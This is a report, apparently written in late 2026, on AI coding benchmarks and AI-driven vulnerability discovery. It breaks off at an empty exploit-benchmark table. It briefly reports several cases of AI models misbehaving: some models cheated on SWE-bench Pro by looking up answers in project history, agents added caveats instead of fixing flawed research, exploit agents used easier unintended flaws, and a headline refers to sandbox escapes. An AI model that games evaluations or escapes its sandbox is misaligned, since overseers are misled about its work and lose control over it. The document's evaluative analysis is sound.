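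People stayed ahead of AI longer in contests with no perfect answer, where the best approximate solution wins. In July 2025, the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak beat an OpenAI model in a ten-hour final in Tokyo, although the model finished ahead of the other 11 finalists. In December, an agent from the Japanese company Sakana AI won a four-hour online contest of the same kind against about 800 people.

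"Superhuman" is roughly right for contest problems, but a contest program fits in one file and nobody has to maintain it afterwards. In a conference talk available on Conffab, a software engineer credits AI with "superhuman syntax generation" but says much more work remains on systems such as one with 35 million lines of existing code.

### How SWE-bench works

SWE-bench, which researchers at Princeton University and the University of Chicago released in October 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each problem comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects and starts from a bug report or request that the project's developers have since resolved.

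OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. The model receives the text of a bug report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code. It gets credit only if its change passes every test in two sets that it hasn't seen. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Those in the second set pass on the old code and are run again to check that the change hasn't broken anything else.

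Human programmers have already solved every problem in SWE-bench, since each one comes from a completed fix. A perfect score would only match what they achieved, though a model may work much faster and more cheaply.

| Date | Model | Version of SWE-bench | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Original | 16% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
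| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 93.9% |

Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Many of the 2,294 original problems were unfair, for example because a test checked for a detail that wasn't in the bug report. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's score doubled on the cleaned-up set, so part of the rise from 1.96% to 93.9% comes from the change of test. Scaffolds also improved. In 2023, the researchers gave Claude 2 some of the project's files and marked its single reply, whereas later agents could run the code, see what went wrong and try again.

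### How the scores stopped being reliable

Cleaning up the test did not remove all the unfair problems. OpenAI had at least six engineers re-examine each of 138 Verified problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious defects in 59.4%. In one problem, the tests required a function with a particular name that the description never gave, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the description covered one fault but the tests checked fixes for three.

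The other defect was contamination. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for signs that they had seen the problems before. All three could reproduce a human-written fix or exact details of a problem description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the project's later release notes.

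These figures cast doubt on the 93.9% score. About 82 of the 500 problems are defective (59.4% of 138), which leaves 418 sound ones. A score of 93.9% means about 470 solved, so Mythos Preview must have passed at least 50 problems that OpenAI judged extremely difficult or impossible for anyone. It may have remembered some answers and guessed others from the project's conventions. Anthropic said that Mythos Preview kept its lead over Claude Opus 4.6 when the company excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation, so the improvement is probably real, even though the score itself means little.

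OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from the data company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, and the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But by July OpenAI had withdrawn its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that are too strict, as in Verified, which can lower scores, but others have tests so lax that an incomplete fix passes, which can raise them. Some models had also cheated by looking up the answers in the projects' records of past changes. According to The Decoder, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had removed SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because of this cheating before OpenAI's review.

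### Scores in late 2026

Several newer tests fill the gap. The table gives results from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026. Terminal-Bench tests agents on tasks they carry out by typing commands, and DeepSWE tests coding without human help. The database tasks, which OpenAI wrote itself, involve moving data from one system to another.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
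|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 73.7% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 53.3% | 47.5% | 50.9% | 53.4% |
| OpenAI's database migration tasks | 63.9% | 42.7% | 57.8% | – |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 77.9% on DeepSWE in October, according to *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push* (Cross, 2026). The leading companies' models have similar scores on most of these tests, and a difference of a point or two may come from the scaffold or the instructions. On FrontierCode, for example, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to follow the project's conventions and avoid unnecessary changes.

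The best scores on these tests are 22 to 47 points below 100%, so none of the tests is close to saturated. But OpenAI's table has no scores for human programmers, so a score of 74% can show that one model is better than another without showing that it is near-superhuman.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The people who run a software project also care whether new code is readable, fits the rest of the project and comes with its own tests. METR (2025) had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt changes that human developers had already made to real projects, then ran the developers' tests on its work. The agent never saw the tests, which made them hard to cheat. Its work passed them on 38% of 18 tasks, but METR's reviewers found none of its solutions ready to use as is.

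In a larger study that METR published in March 2026, four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes from models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR allowed for the maintainers' inconsistency. Some of these changes didn't fully fix the problem or broke something else, and others were just poorly written.

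The comparison is harsher on the AI than it looks, because the agents had one try, while a human contributor can usually revise rejected work. The models are also old now. But the comparison still shows that a score of 80% on SWE-bench Verified does not mean that a model can do 80% of a maintainer's repairs.

How much this gap matters for security depends on who is using the code. A defender who repairs a widely used program needs a change that its maintainers will accept and can support for years. An attacker only needs a program that works when needed, even if the code is untidy. Automatic tests may therefore predict AI's value to attackers better than its value to defenders.

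### Whether AI makes programmers faster

In METR's best-known trial, published in July 2025, 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. They expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The tools dated from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence of what programmers gain now, but it is still a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

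METR then tried to repeat the trial with newer tools. In February 2026, it reported that developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. However, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. AI probably helped most on those tasks, so METR thinks the results understate the true gain.

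The companies' own figures are much more dramatic. Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The research group Epoch AI studied contributions to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that on a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI.

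Neither figure measures productivity directly. The amount of code is a poor measure of its value, since a good programmer may improve a program by deleting half of it. Epoch AI relied on three AI models to estimate how long the work would take a person, and a contributor may submit in one day what took several days to write. But these figures describe agents that work for hours, unlike the assistants in METR's first trial, and it's hard to believe that such agents still slow experienced programmers down.

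### Google DeepMind's 88%

No company has published a test in which a model runs a large software project for months. The closest evidence comes from AI companies that use their own models to build new ones. AI was the main author of 91.3% of code changes at Google DeepMind in September 2026, according to Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026), a Chinese business site's article about the company's data. But only 11.9% of merge requests (proposals to add finished changes to the shared code) were autonomous. A human still had to steer or contribute to the rest.

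A request counts as autonomous if a person gave the AI fewer than three rounds of instructions, so the 88% that don't qualify can include successful work. If an engineer set a task, asked for a different approach and then requested one small correction, that work would be in the 88% even if the AI wrote every line. A senior human programmer might need as many comments from a colleague. Still, the figure shows that the company rarely hands the AI a piece of work and simply waits for the result.

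Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research as a whole. This may seem odd when AI writes nine tenths of the code, but Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, helps to explain it. If a share p of a project's time goes on coding, and AI makes coding s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

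1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project runs about 1.4 times as fast (1 / (0.7 + 0.03)). Even instant coding would hardly improve on that, because people would still have to choose what to build and wait for experiments. A single large training run takes months, according to Huxiu.

A month later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that using AI to help build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if progress is getting harder and AI's help is keeping it from slowing.

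Agents working alone on long, open-ended projects have had clear weaknesses. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, describes two agents that tried to do original research. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. When their own reviews turned up problems, they added caveats to their findings instead of fixing the work. They also stopped with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent. Research is less well defined than most software work, but a programmer in charge of a large system also has to notice when the original plan was wrong.

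### Why coding skill carries over to security

A programmer fixing a fault has to read someone else's code, guess the cause, run the program to check, and think again if the guess was wrong. Someone looking for a vulnerability does much the same. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's model working this way. It reads a program's source code, forms a hypothesis about where a flaw might be, and runs the program to confirm or reject it, adding diagnostic code if necessary.

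An agent gets quick and fairly reliable feedback both when fixing bugs and when looking for vulnerabilities. It can run tests on a repair and check a suspected memory error with a standard detection tool, so it can be wrong many times and still reach the right answer. The main difference is that someone fixing a bug starts with a report confirming that something is wrong, while someone looking for vulnerabilities may spend days on code that has none worth finding.

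Mythos Preview went on to find thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Carlini and colleagues write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute its security skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which they say made it better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a programme to give defenders early access to the model, also credits the model's coding and reasoning skills.

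Outsiders can't check how Anthropic trained the model. The statement also doesn't mean the model never saw security material, since any large collection of code and technical writing contains plenty. But if Anthropic is right, a company can't keep a model from becoming good at hacking by leaving out hacking exercises. It would have to give up some of the coding ability its customers pay for, or control who can use the model and for what.

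Coding and security scores are only loosely connected, though. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only 1.4 points on DeepSWE. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks at the first attempt and Sol solved 55.9%. Claude Opus 5, which almost matched Astra on DeepSWE, solved 12.5%, though some of that gap may come from refusals to do security work. Astra also led Sol by 21 points on Terminal-Bench. Skill at exploring a running system may help more with security than skill at writing a clean fix.

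### Security flaws in AI-written code

AI also adds vulnerabilities to software because it writes so much of the code. Human Progress, quoting The Decoder, reports that AI wrote 25% of new code at Google in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and 75% most recently. Human engineers review that code before it is used.

Code can work as intended and still be insecure. A function that looks up a customer by name may pass all its tests, which use ordinary names, yet expose the whole customer database to someone who enters unusual text. SWE-bench and similar tests mostly check that a program does what it should, so a model can score well on them while writing insecure code.

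In 2025, the security company Veracode tested more than 100 models on short coding tasks that could be completed either safely or unsafely. The models' code passed the security checks only 55% of the time (Blake, 2026, *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security*). Veracode chose tasks that each invited a known security mistake, so this doesn't mean that 45% of all AI-written code is vulnerable. Without results for human programmers on the same tasks, the test also can't show that AI is worse than people at writing secure code.

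SusVibes, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests agents on larger tasks. They must add 200 features to real projects, and human programmers had introduced a vulnerability when they first wrote each feature. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were both working and secure. Most of its working solutions were therefore unsafe, and testing whether the features worked would not have revealed this to the user. Because people also got every one of these tasks wrong the first time, the results don't show that AI is more careless than they are.

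The volume of code makes this more serious. If a company writes eight times as much code, flaws per line have to fall by seven eighths to keep the number of new flaws the same. Reviewers also have more to read, so they may spend less time on each change.

A company can use AI to look for flaws in new code before releasing it, and the models best at finding vulnerabilities are much better than those of 2025. They may also write safer code, but their coding scores are weak evidence of that. Veracode found that newer and larger models wrote working code more often than older ones, but the code was hardly more secure.

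## Zero-day discovery: finding flaws nobody knew of

When a company announces that its AI model has found a vulnerability, it may mean any of four things, some much harder to do than others.

In recognition, the model sees a short extract of code, often a single function, and judges whether it contains a flaw. In rediscovery, it gets an old version of a program and has to find a flaw that people have since found and fixed. In discovery, it searches a whole project, which may have millions of lines, for a flaw that nobody has reported. The last achievement is showing that the flaw matters because an attacker could reach it in software people really use and do harm. A photo app that crashes on a damaged file is a nuisance, but the same flaw is serious if a stranger can take over a phone by sending it a picture.

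A model that does well at one of these tasks may do badly at another, because a flaw is much easier to find when the model is given the relevant section of code.

### Why unknown flaws make good tests

Contamination, meaning test answers in a model's training data, can't explain the discovery of an unreported flaw. This is a main reason Carlini and colleagues turned to zero-days when they tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test based on known flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company worried about contamination and built a new version of the test from 20 more recent flaws. While working on the new version, Astra discovered two flaws that weren't part of the test and that the software's makers didn't know about.

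A model that finds a new flaw may still be relying partly on memory. Its training data will include descriptions of thousands of similar flaws, like those a human expert has read, and somebody may have already discussed the supposedly new one on a mailing list.

Tests built on known flaws can also understate a model's ability. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test built on one known flaw gives no credit to a model that finds a different, equally real one. Nobody knows how many flaws a program contains, so nobody can calculate what share a model has found. The paper instead tested whether models could work out an input that would make a program run a chosen piece of its code. The best of the Chinese models tested succeeded in 55.0% of tasks when it could see how close each attempt came. In a separate exercise, five models spent 12 hours on each of 11 programs that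 a fuzzer had already tested for 72 hours. They found 13 confirmed bugs, though a bug isn't always a security flaw.

Reported flaws still have to be confirmed, which is easiest for memory errors. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes outside the space set aside for a piece of data. Programs written in C and C++, which include most operating systems and browsers, are prone to these errors because they manage memory directly. A free tool called AddressSanitizer detects the errors as a program runs, so nobody has to judge the agent's reasoning. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox, and all of them were real.

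Many flaws can't be confirmed with a tool like AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors. If a shop's website lets one customer read another's orders, nothing crashes, and recognizing the flaw requires knowing what the shop intended. A near-perfect record on memory errors therefore may not carry over to other flaws. AddressSanitizer also doesn't show how serious an error is.

### From fuzzing to the AI Cyber Challenge

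Fuzzing still finds many memory errors, but its random inputs rarely meet several precise conditions at once. If a flaw appears only when two unrelated numbers in a file have particular values, a fuzzer may run for years without trying that combination, while a reader of the code can work out the values.

Google announced the first well-known success for this kind of reading in November 2024. Its agent Big Sleep, built by the company's security researchers and Google DeepMind, found a memory error in SQLite, a database engine that most phones and browsers contain. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day Google reported it, before the faulty code reached an official release. Google believed it was the first time an AI agent had found an exploitable memory error in widely used software. The team then fuzzed the same code for 150 hours of processor time without finding the flaw. But the team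 had narrowed Big Sleep's search by starting it from recent changes to the code and asking for flaws similar to earlier ones.

In 2025, the security researcher Heelan used OpenAI's o3 to find a previously unknown flaw in the part of Linux that shares files over a network (*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*). Heelan considered the flaw a good measure of a model's ability because finding it took several steps of reasoning about how different parts of the code interact.

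DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge tested complete systems rather than models. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems searched real open-source software with no human help. Together they found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, or 77%, compared with 37% at the semi-final a year earlier. The 77% is a combined total, so it overstates what any one system could do. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. The average task cost about $152. Teams scored points for both finding and fixing flaws, and the winner, Team Atlanta, got about 393 points to the runner-up's 219.

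Planting flaws lets organisers count what the systems missed, which is impossible with real zero-days. But the people who plant them may choose kinds that are easier to find than flaws that have survived years of review.

### Claude Mythos Preview

By the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the model had found flaws in every major operating system and browser. Using a simple scaffold, Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program and its source code on an isolated computer and asked it to find a vulnerability. Many copies worked at once, each on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then checked whether each finding was real and important. People gave almost no guidance after the first instruction.

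The best-known result is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw had existed for 27 years and let an outsider crash any OpenBSD machine that accepted ordinary internet connections. Finding it required noticing how several small mistakes, mostly harmless alone, could combine. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed it.

The search took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the total is the fairer price. The other runs produced several dozen more findings, which puts the average at a few hundred dollars per finding. The flaw was the most serious one the model found in OpenBSD, but it lets an attacker crash a machine rather than take it over.

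Mythos Preview also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, software that many video services rely on. Shi and colleagues note that fuzzers had run the faulty line more than five million times without detecting the flaw. Finding it was in some ways more impressive than finding the OpenBSD flaw, but Anthropic didn't consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. A flaw in wolfSSL, a security library on billions of devices, mattered much more. Before the developers fixed it, an attacker could have used it to set up a fake bank website that a visitor's browser would accept as genuine.

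Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its predecessors by running each model once on each of about 7,000 starting points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. At the two lowest levels of severity, Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes, more than twice as many as Claude Opus 4.6. Its lead looks bigger in the reports of companies that used it on their own software. According to Anthropic's May update on Project Glasswing, its early-access programme, Mozilla had found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs much of the internet's infrastructure, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical in severity, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than human testers'. These comparisons are less controlled, because a company with a new tool may also search harder.

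### How serious the findings were

A model that finds thousands of flaws also has to rate their severity, since nobody can deal with all of them at once. As of April, Anthropic's outside experts had reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports. They agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%.

By the May update, Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms had checked some of the flaws rated high or critical, and Anthropic had checked a few itself.

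| Findings that the model rated high or critical | Number | Share of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6,202 | – |
| Checked | 1,752 | 100% |
| Real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Real, and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 62.4% |

Anthropic concluded that the model was on track to have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in these projects. The figure comes from applying the confirmed share to the whole group:

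6,202 × 1,094 / 1,752 ≈ 3,873

This assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings would hold up as often as the checked ones. With a sample of 1,752, chance alone would change the total by only a hundred or so. The choice of sample matters much more. Anthropic wrote in April that it sent the most severe findings to human experts first, so the unchecked ones could well hold up less often. If they held up at half the rate, the total would be about 2,500, which is still a very large number of serious flaws for one model to find in a few months.

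The May results are clearly worse than April's 89%. Even among the findings that were real, the experts confirmed the high or critical rating for only 69% (1,094 of 1,587). The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because April's counts agreement on the exact rating and may include less severe findings. But the May sample is larger and deserves more trust, and it shows that Mythos Preview often overrates the severity of its discoveries. Most of the downgraded flaws could still be within one level of the model's rating, as in April.

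### What counts as a true positive

By November, Anthropic's public list had grown to 37,966 findings, and the company reported a true positive rate (the share of checked findings that are real) of 94.2%. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, questioned that rate in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and asked how the rate could have risen from 90.8% when so many findings had turned out to be unusable.

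Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the bug is real, even if someone had already reported it or the project's maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for instance because attackers can't normally reach the code. The security firms decide whether a bug is real before the maintainers give their verdict. Anthropic describes the true-positive rate of 94.2% as only one rough guide to impact. The rate can be correct even if a much smaller share of the findings are new and worth a maintainer's time.

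The maintainers of curl, a heavily reviewed program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Of five earlier Mythos reports, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability, according to VulnCheck. These numbers are small, easy flaws in curl must be rare by now, and VulnCheck says the tool behind the 34 reports leaves the checking to maintainers. Even so, the curl results are a better guide than the 94.2% figure to what a volunteer can expect from findings that no expert has filtered.

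Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's criticism with Anthropic's own figures and found that part of it holds up and part rests on a misreading of those figures.

In June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that there was "something fishy about the data" and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust it without releasing details. He also said it was "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do.

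Schneier's complaint about the data was fair. Outsiders could examine only a small fraction of the findings, and Anthropic had chosen which ones to describe. The company has a good reason for secrecy, since details of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. It also published digital fingerprints of some undisclosed reports. Once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can use its fingerprint to confirm that it existed in April, but not that it is correct. By November, 7,349 findings were public, or 19.4% of the list, so outsiders can now check much more than they could when he wrote.

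His claim about other models has less support. He offered no comparison, and missing data makes Anthropic's claim hard to verify or refute. Mozilla's results also count against his claim, though Mozilla worked with Anthropic.

### Whether the model or the system matters more

The most detailed challenge to Anthropic came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, the code containing two of Mythos Preview's best-known discoveries. All eight recognised a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. The smallest uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. One model explained it fully, a second got most of the way, and another classed the code as sound.

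Fort concludes that the system around the model matters more than the model. In his account, finding flaws involves several tasks, such as choosing which code to read, spotting the mistake and ruling out false alarms, and no model was best at all of them. A company with a well-designed system could therefore use cheap models to scan everything instead of paying for a more capable model to scan only a few places.

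AISLE had already narrowed the search by choosing the code. The models it tested had only to recognise a flaw in an extract, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in an operating system. AISLE's question about the OpenBSD flaw also directed the models to the kind of arithmetic at fault. Semgrep, which makes code-scanning tools, ran a test closer to Anthropic's. It gave models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the files that contained the two flaws and asked them only to look for vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. Fort acknowledges that his tests didn't measure whether small models could search a whole project.

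AISLE's own record is better evidence for its view. Before Mythos Preview existed, AISLE's system had found 15 flaws in OpenSSL, which encrypts a large share of internet traffic. They included all 12 flaws that OpenSSL announced in one security release. The system used models from several companies, and Anthropic's weren't consistently the best. These were real discoveries in heavily reviewed code, so a good system can achieve a lot with models anyone can buy.

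AISLE then tested the idea on a larger scale. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) had ten cheaper models look for 95 flaws that the company's systems had already found in eight open-source projects. The models were given no description of the flaws. Another model judged the answers and credited a finding only if it identified the same mistake, cause and consequences. With four attempts at each flaw, the best model, OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 luna, rediscovered 65 of the 95, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, rediscovered 62.

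Each model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws with four attempts than with one, since a model often missed a flaw on one attempt and found it on the next. Mixing models helped further. Three cheap models, making twelve passes through the whole set between them, found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes by GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128.

The test still made the search much easier than it would be in practice, because it told each model which one to seven files to examine, typically about 900 lines in total. AISLE's AI had already found all 95 flaws, so the test leaves out any it could not find. The flaws were also public, and the models may have read about some of them. Results were worst for C, the language of most operating systems. The typical model found only 31% of the flaws in C code, compared with 81% of those in JavaScript.

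HoF-Bench also gives weaker support to "system over model" than its headline suggests. All ten models ran in the same scaffold, and their best results ranged from 38 flaws to 65, so the choice of model mattered a lot. Changes to the scaffold mattered less. A security briefing about the code raised the overall rediscovery rate by only about two percentage points, and extra rounds of checking barely changed it. Only repeating the search clearly helped. The study also didn't run a frontier model as a detector, so it can't show how much better one would have done.

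A later OpenAI project suggests how much of the task HoF-Bench leaves out. The project's agents first had to choose which parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, were worth reading. They narrowed more than 40 million lines to about 7%, or nearly 3 million, which is about 3,000 times as much code as a model typically had to examine in HoF-Bench. Software can do this narrowing, which supports Fort's point that discovery consists of separate jobs. But when nobody has picked the files, a weaker model has to judge far more harmless code, and each piece could cause a false alarm.

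### False alarms

A day or two after Fort published his results, a reader pointed out that one of the small models also reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after the developers had fixed it. AISLE then tested six models on the repaired code, three times each, and they wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of the 18 attempts, sometimes giving false technical reasons. Only one model was right every time on both the flawed and the repaired code. A model that calls almost everything vulnerable will also flag the real flaws, so the earlier score of eight out of eight is weaker evidence than it seems.

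Large models also tend to flag harmless code. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) tested six leading models of early 2026 on single functions, some flawed and some harmless. The models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless ones. The paper comes from a company whose own specialised model did best, at 9.7%, so the company had an interest in making the others look bad. But the pattern agrees with the result from AISLE, a rival with a different product to sell.

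Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the flawed functions and wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones. Most code is harmless, so at these rates most of the model's reports would be false. In a project with 1,000 functions, 10 of them flawed, it would report about 9 real flaws and about 430 false ones, so only 2% of its reports would be correct.

This is consistent with the finding that 90.6% of Mythos Preview's checked reports were real. Dahiya and colleagues measured the share of harmless code that a model flags, while Anthropic measured the share of reports that were correct. Dahiya and colleagues' models also had to classify code after reading one function, whereas Mythos Preview could run the program, test each suspected flaw and drop those that failed. That ability to check probably accounts for much of the improvement in AI's usefulness for this work.

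Finding flaws without the source code is even harder. When Dahiya and colleagues had the leading models test five working web applications this way, the models found only 4% to 8% of the 118 known flaws. Extra security tools raised this to between 10% and 19%. These models predate GPT-6 Astra, so the best models now would probably find more.

People still check the newest models' findings. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a project to help open-source developers, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits review every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI says that frontier models still produce many false positives, and this carries some weight because the company sells them.

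### Discoveries in late 2026

GPT-6 Astra was a clear advance on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test that the outside security firm ran with OpenAI on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category. Some challenges required a new vulnerability and others could be solved with a known one, so 86 isn't a count of zero-days. Astra did find several zero-days that Sol had missed, including some in widely used software. Irregular describes them only in general terms while it reports them to the people who can fix them.

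In October, OpenAI ran the search of the Linux kernel mentioned above, using a model it was about to release for security work. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports 948 flaws that would let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. According to Markovic's *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), the agents flagged 2,308 suspected flaws within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them (74.7%) in isolated test machines. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. In June, OpenAI had announced only 24 such flaws, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026), though the October run may also have had far more computing power.

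The 948 flaws are probably not all zero-days. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that a third of them "were being publicly discussed". OpenAI's agents proved that the flaws could do harm, which most discovery projects don't attempt for every finding. These proofs still needed checking, because in an early trial human reviewers found that 20 of the agents' 200 claimed successes had used a different unknown flaw from the one the agent was supposed to be testing.

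OpenAI released the model in November as GPT-6 Cyber, for selected customers only. It had also helped to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws*, 2026). Mozilla had already searched Firefox with Mythos Preview that spring and fixed 271 flaws. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but the result suggests that one strong model can miss many flaws that the next one finds. A few days later, Anthropic reported that a new model of its own was better at finding flaws (Kovacs, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, 2026).

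Many of the flaws that AI finds are minor. TechSpot reports that AI tools caught most of the bugs in recent versions of Linux, but that the vast majority of the kernel's catalogued vulnerabilities are low priority or affect obsolete features. Serious flaws also appear to be increasing. Google counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities of all kinds in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, and the number it classed as high-risk rose from 131 to 350. The high-risk share rose slightly, from 2.6% to 3.3%, whereas an increase made up only of trivial reports would have lowered it. These totals include flaws that people found without AI. Google also found that AI-discovered flaws were more likely than others to let an attacker run code remotely (Kovacs, 2026, *Google*). That may be partly because researchers use their best models on internet-facing software.

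People can now find flaws without a restricted model or a million dollars, at least in less carefully reviewed software. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to look for flaws in add-ons for WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites. Within six hours, he had found and reported a critical flaw in an add-on that more than 40,000 sites use.

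## Building exploits and carrying out whole attacks

### From a flaw to an exploit

A memory error usually just crashes a program. To take control, an attacker has to make the program run the attacker's own instructions, and modern systems have several layers of defence against that. For example, operating systems load programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. Browsers run a web page's code in a sandbox, which keeps it from reaching the rest of the computer. One flaw often defeats only one layer, so a complete exploit may need several flaws.

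In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) describe a vulnerability as "not yet an attack". To exploit a flaw, a model has to work out how the running program's memory is arranged and keep making progress through many failed attempts. According to the paper, exploitation has remained difficult for human experts despite decades of research.

### Firefox and ExploitGym

Anthropic's models became much better at building exploits in early 2026. Carlini and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 try to turn flaws in Firefox into working exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. These figures count successful attempts, not separate flaws. They also come from a single program, and two successes are too few to measure the gap between the models precisely.

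ExploitGym covers far more software. Its 898 tasks are based on real flaws in ordinary applications and code libraries, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser, and the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running unauthorized code. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and rejects the attempt if the first agent used a different, easier flaw.

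| Model | Ordinary programs (520 tasks) | Browser engine (185) | Linux kernel (193) | Total (898) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
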